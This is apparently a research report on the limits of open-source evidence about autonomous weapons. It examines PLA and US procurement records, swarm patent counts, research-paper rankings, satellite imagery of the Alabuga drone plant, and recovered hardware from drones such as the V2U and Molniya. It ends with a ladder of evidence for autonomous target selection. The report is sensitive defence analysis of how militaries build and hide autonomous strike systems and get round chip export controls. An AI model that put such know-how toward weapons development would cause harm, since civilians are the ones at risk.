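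In 2021, Fedasiuk and colleagues sorted their contracts by application. Probasco and colleagues had good reason for not sorting their requests the same way. In the requests about space, for example, they could not always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, and the Chinese word for "target" can refer to any object a sensor detects. They included most unclear cases, so a precise percentage based on those decisions would have looked much more reliable than it was.

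Because of this caution, though, readers learn that there were "numerous" requests for one thing and "a handful" for another, but cannot tell whether "numerous" means 30 or 300. The researchers could have handled overlapping tasks by counting one request in several columns, as SIPRI did with weapons that have several autonomous functions, and vague requests by adding an "unclear" column. Readers would then have had rough totals and been able to see how uncertain they were.

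### What the notices suggest about autonomous weapons

American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, establishing its identity and location, tracking it, choosing a weapon and the timing, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last. Software for any of these steps could be used in an autonomous weapon, but it could just as well help an officer who makes every decision to fire.

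Some requests come closer to the critical functions. PLA units asked for help with torpedo homing and with missiles' ability to distinguish targets from background clutter. Another unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. These requests are good evidence that parts of the PLA want weapons that steer themselves better and drones that need fewer operators, but they do not show whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

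Fedasiuk and colleagues report that the PLA's ground force spent about $900,000 on "drone swarm targets" in a 2020 contract, and that the notice does not specify how the targets would be used. Elsewhere they describe the ground force's most expensive public AI contract, at $890,000, as the development of a drone swarm. The two descriptions almost certainly refer to the same contract. If the drones are targets for gunners to practise on, the contract is evidence of defence against swarms, but a researcher who saw only the second description might count it as a swarm weapon.

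The clearest candidate for a Chinese autonomous weapon in the 2021 report is the ASN-301, a copy of Israel's Harpy. Fedasiuk and colleagues mention it as an example of what Chinese suppliers advertise, and it did not come from a contract notice. They also used research papers to show what military laboratories were studying. CSET concluded that laboratories linked to the PLA were working on target recognition and fire control that "may be used" in lethal autonomous weapons, and that some PLA officers had serious reservations about such weapons. Some of the suppliers also hold drone swarm patents, which are a separate indicator.

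The absence of major weapons from the requests is weak evidence about whether China is developing autonomous ones, because those contracts would probably go to state-owned companies without an open request. Components for a small weapon, such as a cheap loitering munition, could easily appear in an open notice, but a researcher might not recognise them.

The requests most likely to involve autonomous weapons are those for robots and autonomous vehicles, and Probasco and colleagues left most of these to later reports. CSET did not appear to have released such a report by autumn 2026. The newest titles on its *Reports* page, from September, cover other subjects, such as tracking AI chips and allied military operations.

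In a shorter article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick extend the search into 2026. They describe a request for a system that would use a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to command a group of uncrewed vehicles, but do not say whether the vehicles would carry weapons. They argue for restricting chip exports to China, so they chose examples that show links between American technology and the PLA. They acknowledge that the documents do not support comprehensive claims about which systems the PLA has adopted. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises another article by CSET researchers, who report that the PLA is testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles and for finding targets on land, at sea and in space.

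Based on the notices, several PLA units are very likely paying for technology that autonomous weapons would need. Researchers can also use the notices to identify units and suppliers to watch. The notices do not give a count of weapons or programmes, and nothing CSET has published from them shows a fielded weapon attacking without approval. On this evidence, a researcher listing countries could reasonably put China under "buying relevant components", but would need other sources to list it as owning autonomous weapons.

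### American contracts and the words "artificial intelligence"

The United States publishes more, but its data has different gaps. The government's *Contract Award Data* page says that federal agencies must report contract actions worth $10,000 or more, and that anyone can search them by keyword. The cheapest contract in CSET's 2020 sample, a $1,300 alarm, would not have to appear. A contract action can also be a change to an existing contract, so a long project may produce dozens of records. Secrecy affects when the government releases data as well as what it releases. The General Services Administration's *Contract Awards API* describes a system in which the release of Defense Department contracts depends partly on when officials signed them.

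Searching these records for "artificial intelligence" would miss many that are relevant to autonomous weapons. The US Army's 2026 budget proposal included $726 million for small uncrewed aircraft, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America’s Military Buying in 2026?*. A budget line for drones need not mention AI, even if some of them can recognise targets. The same search would also return chatbots for office staff and software that schedules repairs. Adding the word "drone" would find the Army's aircraft, but would include those that a soldier flies entirely by hand.

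Fedasiuk and colleagues put Chinese military spending on AI at between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year and judged it to be "likely on par" with American spending. This range can easily mislead because its two ends measure different kinds of spending in different years. The lower figure is their minimum estimate for equipment in 2020. The upper one, from an earlier CSET study, is a ceiling for defence-related AI research in 2018. Total spending on both could therefore exceed $2.7 billion.

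Whether Chinese and US spending looks equal also depends largely on how the researcher classifies drones. CSET's study cites 2020 estimates of $800 million to $1.3 billion for US spending on AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for uncrewed and autonomous systems. Vehicles made up more than a third of the Chinese contracts, so a fair comparison would include both US ranges. Together they total $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, mostly above the Chinese figures.

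Fedasiuk and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties, including different definitions of AI and the different purchasing power of the two currencies. The two countries also differ in who counts as a buyer. Chinese procurement records treat state-owned arms companies as part of the military, so a missile maker that orders a circuit board can appear as a buyer. When an American missile maker orders one, the order is a private transaction, not a government contract. Counting notices would therefore make China appear more active even if both countries were building the same missile.

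Researchers cannot correct for secrecy by multiplying each country's visible spending by some factor, because they would need the classified budgets to calculate that factor. The 2020 notices show that the PLA classified about an eighth of its listed contract awards, but they do not show what share of the money those awards represented, and there is no reason to assume that the American share is the same.

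## Patents and research papers

Before an army can buy a drone swarm, engineers have to work out how the drones will fly together without colliding. They often publish that work in patents or research papers, sometimes years before any contract. These documents can reveal military interest earlier than the procurement notices CSET collected, but the work they describe is further from a finished weapon.

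### Applications, grants and families

A patent applicant asks a government office for the exclusive right to use an invention for a limited time. The application describes how the invention works and lists the features the applicant wants to protect. The office grants the patent if an examiner accepts that the invention is new and not obvious. Each patent applies only in one country or region, so applicants often file in several. The documents that cover one invention form a patent family.

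Suppose a laboratory in Arland invents a way for loitering munitions to divide targets among themselves. It applies for a patent in Arland, the United States and Germany, and the first two countries grant it. That makes three applications, two granted patents and one family. The applications show that the laboratory worked on the problem and thought the result worth the fees. The grants show that two examiners found the method new, but examiners don't check whether it works in combat or whether Arland's army wants it. Counting families comes closest to counting inventions, but it doesn't show how many programmes exist, because one programme can produce dozens of inventions while another keeps all its work secret.

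### How analysts find defence patents

Patent counts depend heavily on whether documents or inventions are counted. In a study for the European Commission, *Investigating the capabilities and the competitiveness of the EU*, Caviggioli, De Marco and Scellato (2020) searched about ten million patent families from twelve large patent offices for 2002–15. They identified defence patents by owner (using arms companies listed by SIPRI), by classification code, and by military keywords in the text. They found 220,858 patents, but only 85,034 families after grouping the documents for each invention. The number of patents was therefore 2.6 times the number of inventions.

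Searching for patents by classification code and searching by owner produce different errors. Patent offices file weapons under the code F41, which also includes archery bows. They may file software that steers a drone swarm under a general code for vehicle control, along with software for crop sprayers. Searching by owner picks up everything an arms company patents, military or not. Caviggioli and colleagues reduced this problem by separating out "hybrid" companies, which earn less than half their revenue from arms. They also left out Chinese patents, so their finding that the United States produced about 43 per cent of defence inventions can't be used to rank it against China.

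*AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few patent counts with a measured error rate. It used a language model trained on hand-labelled patents. Of the patents the model marked as AI, 97.0 per cent were correct, and it found 91.3 per cent of the real AI patents. For every 1,000 patents it marked, about 30 would therefore not be AI patents, and it would have missed about 92 that were. The researchers checked the Chinese results less directly, through citations and vocabulary. These checks all concern AI in general, which is much easier to recognise in a patent than an autonomous weapon is.

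Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after its first filing, so in December 2026 the record is fairly complete only to the middle of 2025. The law firm Mathys & Squire counted 126 anti-drone filings in the year to March 2025, up from 99, as The Star's *Beijing tops anti-drone patent league, study reveals* (2026) reported a year later. If the firm counted by filing date, some applications from the last six months of that period were probably still unpublished, and the real increase was more than 27 per cent. If it counted by publication date, most of the inventions dated from 2022 and 2023.

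The publication delay also varies. Applicants can ask for early publication, and some Chinese applicants evidently do, because Reuters journalists had read applications from June 2025 by that October. Applicants who file only in the United States can keep an application unpublished unless the patent office grants it. Comparisons of the latest years can therefore favour China for purely procedural reasons.

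### 930 swarm filings against 60

In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal published a much-repeated comparison of Chinese and US patent applications related to swarm intelligence. Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*, which retells the article, reports that Chinese defence contractors, military institutes and military-linked universities had published at least 930 applications since the start of 2022. About 60 had been published in the United States, at least ten of them from Chinese organisations.

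The ratio of more than 15 to one compares figures that count different things. The Chinese figure counts applications by owner, but the American one, as quoted in Brane Space's *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare* (2026), covers filings "in the U.S." by anyone. Removing the ten Chinese filings from the American figure leaves at most about 50. Removing American civilian filings as well, to match the Chinese figure, would widen China's lead further, while adding secret American inventions would narrow it.

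"Swarm intelligence" is also an ambiguous search term. In computing, it often means a family of problem-solving methods that imitate animals, which engineers use for tasks such as scheduling deliveries. The article mentions algorithms based on ants, coyotes and whales. If a military university used one of these to design a radar antenna, its patent could match the search without involving drones. Unless the journalists removed such cases by hand, the 930 probably include some.

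Other filings clearly concern combat. In one project, which led to a patent in April 2024, Chinese engineers trained simulated defending drones to choose the most vulnerable enemy aircraft, as hawks choose prey, and attacking drones to evade them, as pigeons do. In a five-against-five test, the defenders destroyed all five attackers in 5.3 seconds. This is good evidence that the engineers were studying autonomous target selection, but poor evidence that they had a working weapon. According to the aerospace engineer Justin Bradley, the main difficulty is getting such algorithms to work on real drones in realistic combat.

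PatSnap's *Drone Swarm Control Patent Landscape 2026* (2026), from a company that sells patent data, reverses the ranking. It finds only 158 families, names the United States as the leading place to file and puts the peak in 2019. PatSnap counted families from every kind of owner, while the Journal counted applications from military-linked ones. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because 930 applications would normally belong to far more than 158 families. The two searches must also have used "swarm" very differently. Chinese military-linked organisations clearly file many patents in this area, but neither total reliably measures their lead.

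### Reading patents alongside papers and tenders

Individual documents can be more informative than totals. In an investigation published in the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. Two dozen of the patents and tenders were for drones that could recognise and track targets and work in formation with little human intervention. In one patent filing, Beihang University described using a DeepSeek model to improve a swarm's decisions when targeting small, low-flying aircraft. Reuters could not establish whether all the products had been built.

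Reuters also found 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, which the United States barred from export to China in 2022. They came from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with a history of defence research. The same institutions filed 15 AI patents that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. These figures are useful for studying export controls, but many patents that mention a chip have nothing to do with weapons.

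The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* describes a later Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents on distillation, the training of a small AI model on the outputs of a larger one. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had analysed more than 60 papers, and Reuters identified about two dozen further cases. In a 2024 paper, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video and assist targeting decisions even after losing its communications link. An autonomous weapon would need that ability, but it is unclear from the word "assist" whether a person or the drone makes the decision.

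Neither investigation shows what share of Chinese military research concerns autonomous weapons, because the journalists were looking for particular kinds of document. Combining sources also risks counting one project several times, since a laboratory may publish a paper, patent the method and then win a contract to develop it. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, combined the same three kinds of record to study the PLA's use of AI in intelligence work. That is a sensible way to check a claim, but to count programmes from such a collection, researchers would first have to link the documents by inventor, institution and subject.

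### From a patent to a weapon

Patent counts are an imperfect measure of military strength, partly because countries reward filing differently. The argument for using them is that invention costs money, so the country with more patents is probably trying harder and will have better weapons later. But Andy White, a partner at Mathys & Squire, says China has encouraged filings for a decade, partly with financial incentives. TechRound reports that the firm counted 82 anti-drone filings for China, 22 for the United States and six for South Korea. The incentives may explain some of that difference.

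Still, investors evidently see some value in Chinese AI patents, so the patents shouldn't be dismissed as padding. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a Stanford University summary of the study by Fang and colleagues, reports that AI patents carry a stock market premium over other patents in both countries, including those held by Chinese universities and state-owned companies. Investors are judging commercial value, which may have little to do with combat.

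Secrecy is a bigger problem for counting weapons. When a US agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the application and the grant (Federal Register, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists reported 5,792 secrecy orders in effect in 2018, and a more recent video, *Your patent sucks*, gives 6,543. Most concern technology with military relevance.

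China has a separate system for national defence patents, which stay confidential until the government declassifies them. The regulation, available from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, excludes top-secret inventions even from that system. In 2018 the Chinese military released details of 4,038 defence patents granted over about three years, according to Go Taikonauts (2018). The details included titles, owners and classification codes. The main fields, such as radar and satellite navigation, also had civilian uses.

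That release implies at least 1,300 Chinese defence patents a year, about ten times the 132 new secrecy orders that FAS reported for the United States in fiscal year 2017. But the comparison can't show which country hides more, because the two systems handle inventions differently and American contractors can keep an invention secret without applying for a patent.

Software also often goes unpatented, because many countries restrict patents on pure software and a company may prefer to keep its code secret. The update that let all of Arland's munitions attack without approval would probably not appear in any patent database. Caviggioli and colleagues classified 9.8 per cent of defence inventions as computer technology, so the record isn't empty, but nobody knows how much software is missing from it.

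Companies patent many inventions they never sell, sometimes to block competitors or satisfy a funder. CNIPA's *Beijing*, an old page from China's patent office, puts the "implementation rate" of defence patents at 70 per cent. That figure, even if accurate, covers patents in the secret system, so it can't be applied to the 930 public filings on swarms.

### Rankings of research papers

Research papers avoid some of these problems, since academics publish them for recognition and usually don't pay an examiner. But papers are no easier to count. *Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, December 2016) ranked institutions by their number of papers in Microsoft's academic index. The AI rankings covered five topics for 2011–16, and the robotics rankings used the terms "autonomous systems", "robotics" and "mobile robots" for 2000–16. American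 universities dominated, especially Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, MIT and Berkeley.

Boulanin, writing for SIPRI, called the measure imperfect because it covered only English-language papers and did not account for their quality. In the lists, the Vattikuti Urology Institute and the Cleveland Clinic appear under robotics, almost certainly because of robotic surgery. Deutsche Telekom and the network security company Arbor Networks appear under "autonomous systems", a term that internet engineers use for networks under a single operator's control. The Robotics Institute has its own entry although it is part of Carnegie Mellon. The lists place Nanyang Technological University, which is in Singapore, in South Korea, so anyone counting entries by country would first have to correct the lists.

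The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, counts only the most-cited 10 per cent of papers. By this measure, China led in 69 of 74 technologies in 2021–25, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* in The Strategist. In both advanced robotics and autonomous systems operation, China produced more than three times as many of these papers as the next country and had at least eight of the ten leading institutions.

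SIPRI found the United States in the lead and ASPI found China in the lead, but these results can't be compared to show a change over time, because the searches differ in language, subject and treatment of quality. ASPI's figures over time are better evidence of change. In aircraft engines, China's share of highly cited research rose from almost nothing in 2005 to about 75 per cent in 2025, according to ASPI's *Research*. Yet e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* uses the same field to illustrate that highly cited papers don't necessarily bring engineering skill. ASPI presents its tracker as a measure of research effort, not of current capability.

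Adding the word "military" to a search doesn't limit the results to weapons. *Military Applications of Machine Learning* (2024) finds that the United States, China, the United Kingdom and South Korea publish the most on the subject, but the main themes of this literature include psychological disorders and military medicine. A study that predicts which soldiers will develop depression fits that subject but would be a false positive in a count of weapons research.

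### Why path planning could be for parcels or munitions

Path planning is software that finds a good route between two points. In a simple version, the program compares possible routes by giving each one a cost:

cost = distance + w × danger

The weight w sets how long a detour is worth making to avoid danger. The danger might be power lines for a delivery drone or air defence radars for a loitering munition, but the equation and most of the code could be the same. When a paper tests the method on a simulated map with a few circles labelled "threats", readers can't tell which use its authors intended, if any.

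Boulanin explains that most enabling technologies are not fundamentally civilian or military at the basic and applied research stages. The difference usually emerges during development, when engineers design for a particular user. Researchers can look for clues outside the main text, such as a military funder, test images of tanks or a later contract. An author's employer is a weaker clue, because universities with defence links also do civilian work. Even when an army certainly uses a path planner, that is evidence only of autonomous navigation.

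Researchers also use citations to trace dual use. Caviggioli and colleagues counted a civilian invention as dual-use if a later defence patent cited it, and found that about 1.5 per cent of non-military inventions qualified. IBM, Samsung and Microsoft owned the most of these. Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) found little movement of AI between the civilian and defence sectors in European and German citation networks. But an army that buys a commercial drone or downloads free software creates no patent citation, so military use of civilian technology could be heavy even when the citation rate is low.

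### Signs of direction

Defenders of these indicators can reply that the indicators show where research is heading and were never meant to count weapons. Their best example is Iran, which ranked fourth in highly cited papers on drones, swarming and collaborative robots in 2011–15. According to an article in The Strategist, earlier Iranian research pointed to the strike drones Iran later used. But the example was chosen with hindsight, and a fair test would also count the other high-ranking countries that never built such drones. Iran's Shahed 136 also flies to preset coordinates, so the papers could have correctly indicated an interest in drones while misleading anyone looking for autonomous target selection.

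Research and industry claims can also support each other. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a major developer of swarms, says that one person can control 96 of its drones and that the drones can complete a mission without any signal. Claims of progress in China's civilian drone sector make this more plausible, but they don't show whether a person picks the targets before the signal is lost.

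Patents and papers are stronger evidence of who works with whom, because they name inventors, authors and institutions. ASPI tracks Chinese universities' defence links. According to The Strategist, its latest findings show that Chinese research cooperation with Iran, including on dual-use technologies, has slowly grown closer over about 15 years. An analyst could use joint papers to identify which laboratories to watch, then check their later patents and contracts for work on target selection.

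## Satellite images, recovered hardware and battlefield reports

Satellites can photograph the factory where a weapon is produced, and an army can collect the pieces of weapons used against it. Photographs and debris are more direct evidence of real weapons than patents or contracts. But they usually don't show whether software or a person chose the target, which researchers must know to count autonomous weapons.

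### What a satellite can see

Each pixel in the sharpest commercial satellite images covers about 30 centimetres of ground. The Shahed 136 attack drone, which Russia calls the Geran, is about 3.5 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, so outdoors it fills roughly 12 pixels by eight, enough to recognise a triangular outline. In the free images from the European Union's Copernicus satellites, where a pixel covers at least 10 metres, the drone is too small to see, but a new factory hall is easy to find.

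Analysts can use satellite images to measure large airframes and submarines, count hangars, and spot launch rails or fresh craters on a test range. A long wingspan suggests a long range, but analysts can't tell from it how targets are selected.

People on the ground can also hide their activity from satellites. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo there, found that crews in Libyan ports stopped unloading during the daily 90 minutes of daytime commercial coverage, or worked at night, and used shipping containers as screens. A single clear photograph of an empty quay would therefore have been misleading. The panel responded by requiring several warning signs before it reported a ship.

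### From factory floor to monthly output

The drone plant in Russia's Alabuga special economic zone, near Yelabuga in Tatarstan, is one of the best-documented cases. In June 2023 the White House released a satellite photograph confirming its location, according to Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant*. A satellite photograph can't show what is made inside a building, but Russian television later showed the plant's drones. Sebastian, Cotovio and colleagues (2025), in *Russia lifts lid on secretive drone factory*, describe the plant's head standing among rows of black triangular drones.

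Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, compared images of the site over time. Between May 2022 and July 2023, workers cleared a dump next to the two main production halls and began filling the wet ground with dirt. By late November, there were tyre tracks in the snow and parallel rows of pillars. The analysts estimated from the pillars that the site would gain one or two buildings, with a combined floor space about equal to that of one existing hall. They also saw less snow on the roofs of the production halls, which suggests that the halls were heated but doesn't show that they were busy.

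The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington (CSIS, 2026) followed the expansion further. The complex grew from two buildings under construction in late 2021 to 17 facilities with up to 116 buildings by early 2026. It then covered more than 2.82 million square metres and included housing for about 20,000 people.

To turn floor area into output, an analyst has to assume how workers use the floor. A simple version of the calculation is:

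monthly output = (floor area × share used for assembly ÷ space per drone) × (working days ÷ days per drone)

Suppose a satellite shows a hall of 40,000 square metres in Arland. The analyst assumes that assembly takes up half of it, that each drone needs 50 square metres, and that workers finish a drone in four days and work 24 days a month:

(40,000 × 0.5 ÷ 50) × (24 ÷ 4) = 2,400

Only the floor area comes from the image. If a night shift cuts the assembly time to two days, output doubles to 4,800 with no visible change to the roof. If all three assumptions could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 300 to 19,200.

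The best-known estimates for Alabuga, from the Institute for Science and International Security, are instead based on the number of Shaheds that Russia launched at Ukraine. Adding any growth in Russian stocks and subtracting drones from other suppliers gives a rough figure for production. The institute estimated that the plant had built about 4,500 drones by April 2024, and expected it to complete its order of 6,000 by September 2024, a year before the deadline. These figures imply production of about 300 drones a month in mid-2024.

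CSIS gives a much higher figure for early 2026, more than 5,500 units a month, but introduces it with the word "reportedly". The images are consistent with rapid growth, but the figure doesn't come from them. NV's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show* later presented the figure as CSIS's estimate of production capacity, which is how much a plant could make rather than how much it does. A reader who saw only that article would misunderstand both what the figure measured and how CSIS obtained it. NV also quotes Ukrainian intelligence on a Russian plan to make up to 11,000 attack drones in August. That figure covers the whole country and several models, so it doesn't show that Alabuga had doubled its output.

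Even estimates of the site's area are hard to compare. Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* (2026) reports that Radio Liberty's analysts found the site grew by 340 hectares between May 2025 and May 2026. CSIS's figure for the entire drone complex is only about 282 hectares, so the two must have drawn their boundaries differently. The Kyiv Post headline mentions only the factory, but the text mentions the special economic zone, which is not used only for drones. Workforce estimates differ too. UNN's *Russian drone factory in Alabuga rapidly expanding* reports that CNN expected the expansion to accommodate up to 40,000 workers, twice the number that CSIS thought the housing could hold.

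New buildings may also stand empty for a while. NV's *Russia expands Shahed drone plant in Tatarstan, satellite photos show* points out that images cannot show when production lines inside them will start. Even an exact count of the drones produced would not be a count of autonomous weapons, because the standard Shahed flies to preset coordinates. Satellite images would look the same if the plant began fitting every drone with a camera and target-recognition software.

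### The V2U and its circuit boards

Wreckage can reveal details that satellite images miss. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published its findings on the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, on 9 June 2025. It had first noticed the drone at a public event in Kazan in September 2024, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The directorate described the V2U's main feature as its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

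The directorate lists a camera and a Chinese minicomputer, the Leetop A203, among the V2U's parts. The minicomputer is built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module that can run image-recognition software without an outside connection. The drone has only one satellite navigation receiver, probably because Ukrainian jamming makes such navigation unreliable. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* adds that a modem connects through a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and that the drone presumably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain.

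A camera and a computer of this kind could do at least three jobs:

1. Recognise the ground below, so that the drone can navigate without satellites.
2. Keep the drone pointed at a target that an operator has picked.
3. Search for objects of a certain type and choose one to attack.

Only the third would make the V2U an autonomous weapon under the definition used here. All three need much the same hardware, so finding the hardware does not show which one the drone was doing. The modem adds to the uncertainty because, according to UNITED24 Media, operators can take manual control and steer by the camera picture. The Ukrainian directorate may have recovered software that shows how the drone was operating, but this can't be determined from the published list of parts.

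Reports of heavy V2U use come mainly from Serhii Flash, a Ukrainian who follows Russian drones. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (2025) relays his posts, which reported 30 to 50 sorties a day across three areas of the front in May 2025. If that rate lasted, Russia was flying roughly 900 to 1,500 a month. The posts are good evidence that the V2U was more than a prototype, but an observer who sees a drone dive on a lorry usually can't tell whether a person or the drone's software chose the target.

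Later articles have been less careful than the early ones. Among the early ones, Long War Journal qualified its account with "If these reports are true", and TechRadar noted that no other source had independently confirmed the classification. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, later stated as fact that V2U munitions identify targets without a human operator. A researcher could collect half a dozen articles about the V2U and still have only two underlying sources, the directorate and Flash.

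Component analysis is much more useful for studying supply. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin module in a newer Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. Markings on the module showed that it was made in March 2025, so Russia must have obtained it after the West imposed sweeping export restrictions. Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, but resellers offer it widely for a few hundred dollars.

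### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that software had chosen the target. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular station and then pick an object there by itself, most likely a propane tank. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

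The case for autonomy is stronger here than with the V2U because it combines several clues. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists them:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside.
- The computer's contents were not encrypted, so experts could examine stored terrain images and code that indicated which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

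The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have steered it by radio. Some drones in Ukraine receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, but a cable would leave traces in the wreckage, and none of the published accounts mentions one. A drone that selects its own targets needs no antenna, but neither does one that flies to set coordinates, and stored terrain images would help the latter get there. Investigators can tell which kind this was only by examining its code.

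Outsiders have confirmed only some of this. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the remains of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that they contained its module. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, and the description of the code comes from the Ukrainian side. Ukraine has an interest in tighter controls on chips that reach Russia, which is a reason to want the code published. It is not a reason to assume that the officials invented the code, especially since similar wreckage had turned up before the attack.

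The point of impact does not show what the drone was aiming for, because it hit a building on its way and never reached a target. Even if investigators proved every detail, the CCW's exclusion for targets that people have determined themselves would leave room to argue about whether the drone was an autonomous weapon. One could say that people chose the petrol station as the target and the software only decided where to strike it, or that the software chose a propane tank as the target. The second reading fits the usual meaning of "select" better, since the code reportedly listed tanks as a type of target, but a government defending such a drone would surely prefer the first.

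### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Much of the argument about Libya concerns two sentences in the UN panel's 2021 report. In the first, the panel says that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, hunted down and "remotely engaged" retreating forces and supply convoys. In the second, it says that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

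The first sentence uses the word "or", so it does not identify which weapon carried out any particular attack. "Remotely engaged" could equally describe an attack by a person at a screen or by software. In the second sentence, "without requiring" means that the weapon can work without a connection, not that it had none on the day. The sentence would also fit a munition that lost contact with its operator after locking on to a truck the operator had picked.

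The panel's evidence that the weapon reached Libya is firmer. Its table of embargo violations lists the transfer of the Kargu-2, which the panel identified on 27 May 2020, and names Turkey as responsible. The passage on the attacks gives no date, place or victim for a Kargu-2 strike and describes no recovered software. Newspapers that announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon therefore claimed more than the panel had written. The manufacturer's later denial doesn't settle the question either, because the company had a reason to stress human control.

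The same table lists a Harpy, identified in Libya in April 2020. There is much less dispute that the Harpy meets most definitions of autonomous than that the Kargu-2 does, so it might have made a better test case, but the table records its transfer and not an attack.

### Ukrainian drones that lose their link

Jamming gives both armies in Ukraine a reason to let drones finish an attack alone. In most such systems, a pilot selects the target and software steers the drone for the last stretch. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the range at which software can recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in good conditions.

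As well as affecting accuracy, the extra distance gives the software more time in which it could lose the chosen vehicle. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36. If the software loses the vehicle, its settings determine whether it switches to another or breaks off the attack, and makers rarely publish those settings.

The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian reconnaissance and attack drone, is a typical example. Vision of Humanity reports that it can recognise 64 categories of military equipment and continue an attack autonomously after losing its GPS or radio signal. "Continue" suggests that the attack had already begun, perhaps against a target that a person had chosen, but software that can recognise 64 categories could also find a new target. The website describes no particular attack, so researchers can learn from it what the drone can supposedly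 do, but not how often it has done so.

Other makers are more explicit about the operator's role. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026) says that the P1-SUN Long, an interceptor drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall, can detect an aircraft by itself at up to 800 metres, but locks on and attacks only after an operator confirms the target. If the interceptor always works this way, it falls outside the definition used here, although its description includes the words "AI" and "automatically".

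The clearest case from Ukraine is a drone that Mykhailo Fedorov described in July 2026, shortly after he was dismissed as defence minister. He said it chooses targets autonomously, with no radio connection to a pilot. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports him saying that Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. A minister would know about such tests, and few governments volunteer this kind of information. But Fedorov also promotes robotic warfare, and he named the maker of an AI weapon then being tested in Ukraine among the companies he might join.

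### A ladder of evidence

These cases are easier to compare if researchers rank the evidence by how many other explanations it excludes:

1. **Claim.** A maker, owner or enemy states that the weapon can select targets.
2. **Presence.** Photographs, wreckage or delivery records show that the weapon reached a war.
3. **Hardware.** Recovered parts could run target-recognition software.
4. **Software.** Investigators find target categories and working code on the weapon, so it had the function when it flew.
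5. **Circumstances.** Evidence from a particular attack, such as radio silence, rules out an operator's choice during the flight.
6. **Logs.** The weapon's own records show which object it picked, when, and whether anybody sent a command.

The fifth rung counts only if the fourth is also met, because a missile flying to coordinates can be silent too. Logs can show whether the software selected a target. Suppose Arland's neighbour recovers one of Arland's munitions after the border clash, and its log shows that an operator locked on to vehicle 7 at 14:02:11 and that the link failed four seconds later. If the record ends there, the software only steered. If the next line shows a switch to vehicle 12 at 14:02:20, the software selected a target.

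| Case | Observed | Inferred | Claimed without published proof | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saker Scout | No particular attack | – | It continues an attack after losing its link | 1 |
| Ukrainian drone in Crimea | No published wreckage or data | – | It chose its own targets in test strikes | 1 |
| Kargu-2, Libya | The panel recorded its transfer | It took part in attacks on retreating forces | Its programming let it attack without a data link | 2 |
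| V2U | Camera, Jetson Orin, modem | It recognises terrain | It searches for and selects targets | 3 |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia | Jetson Orin modules in two similar drones | The fatal drone was heading for a propane tank | The code listed target types, and the group was silent | 3, or 5 if the Ukrainian account is right |

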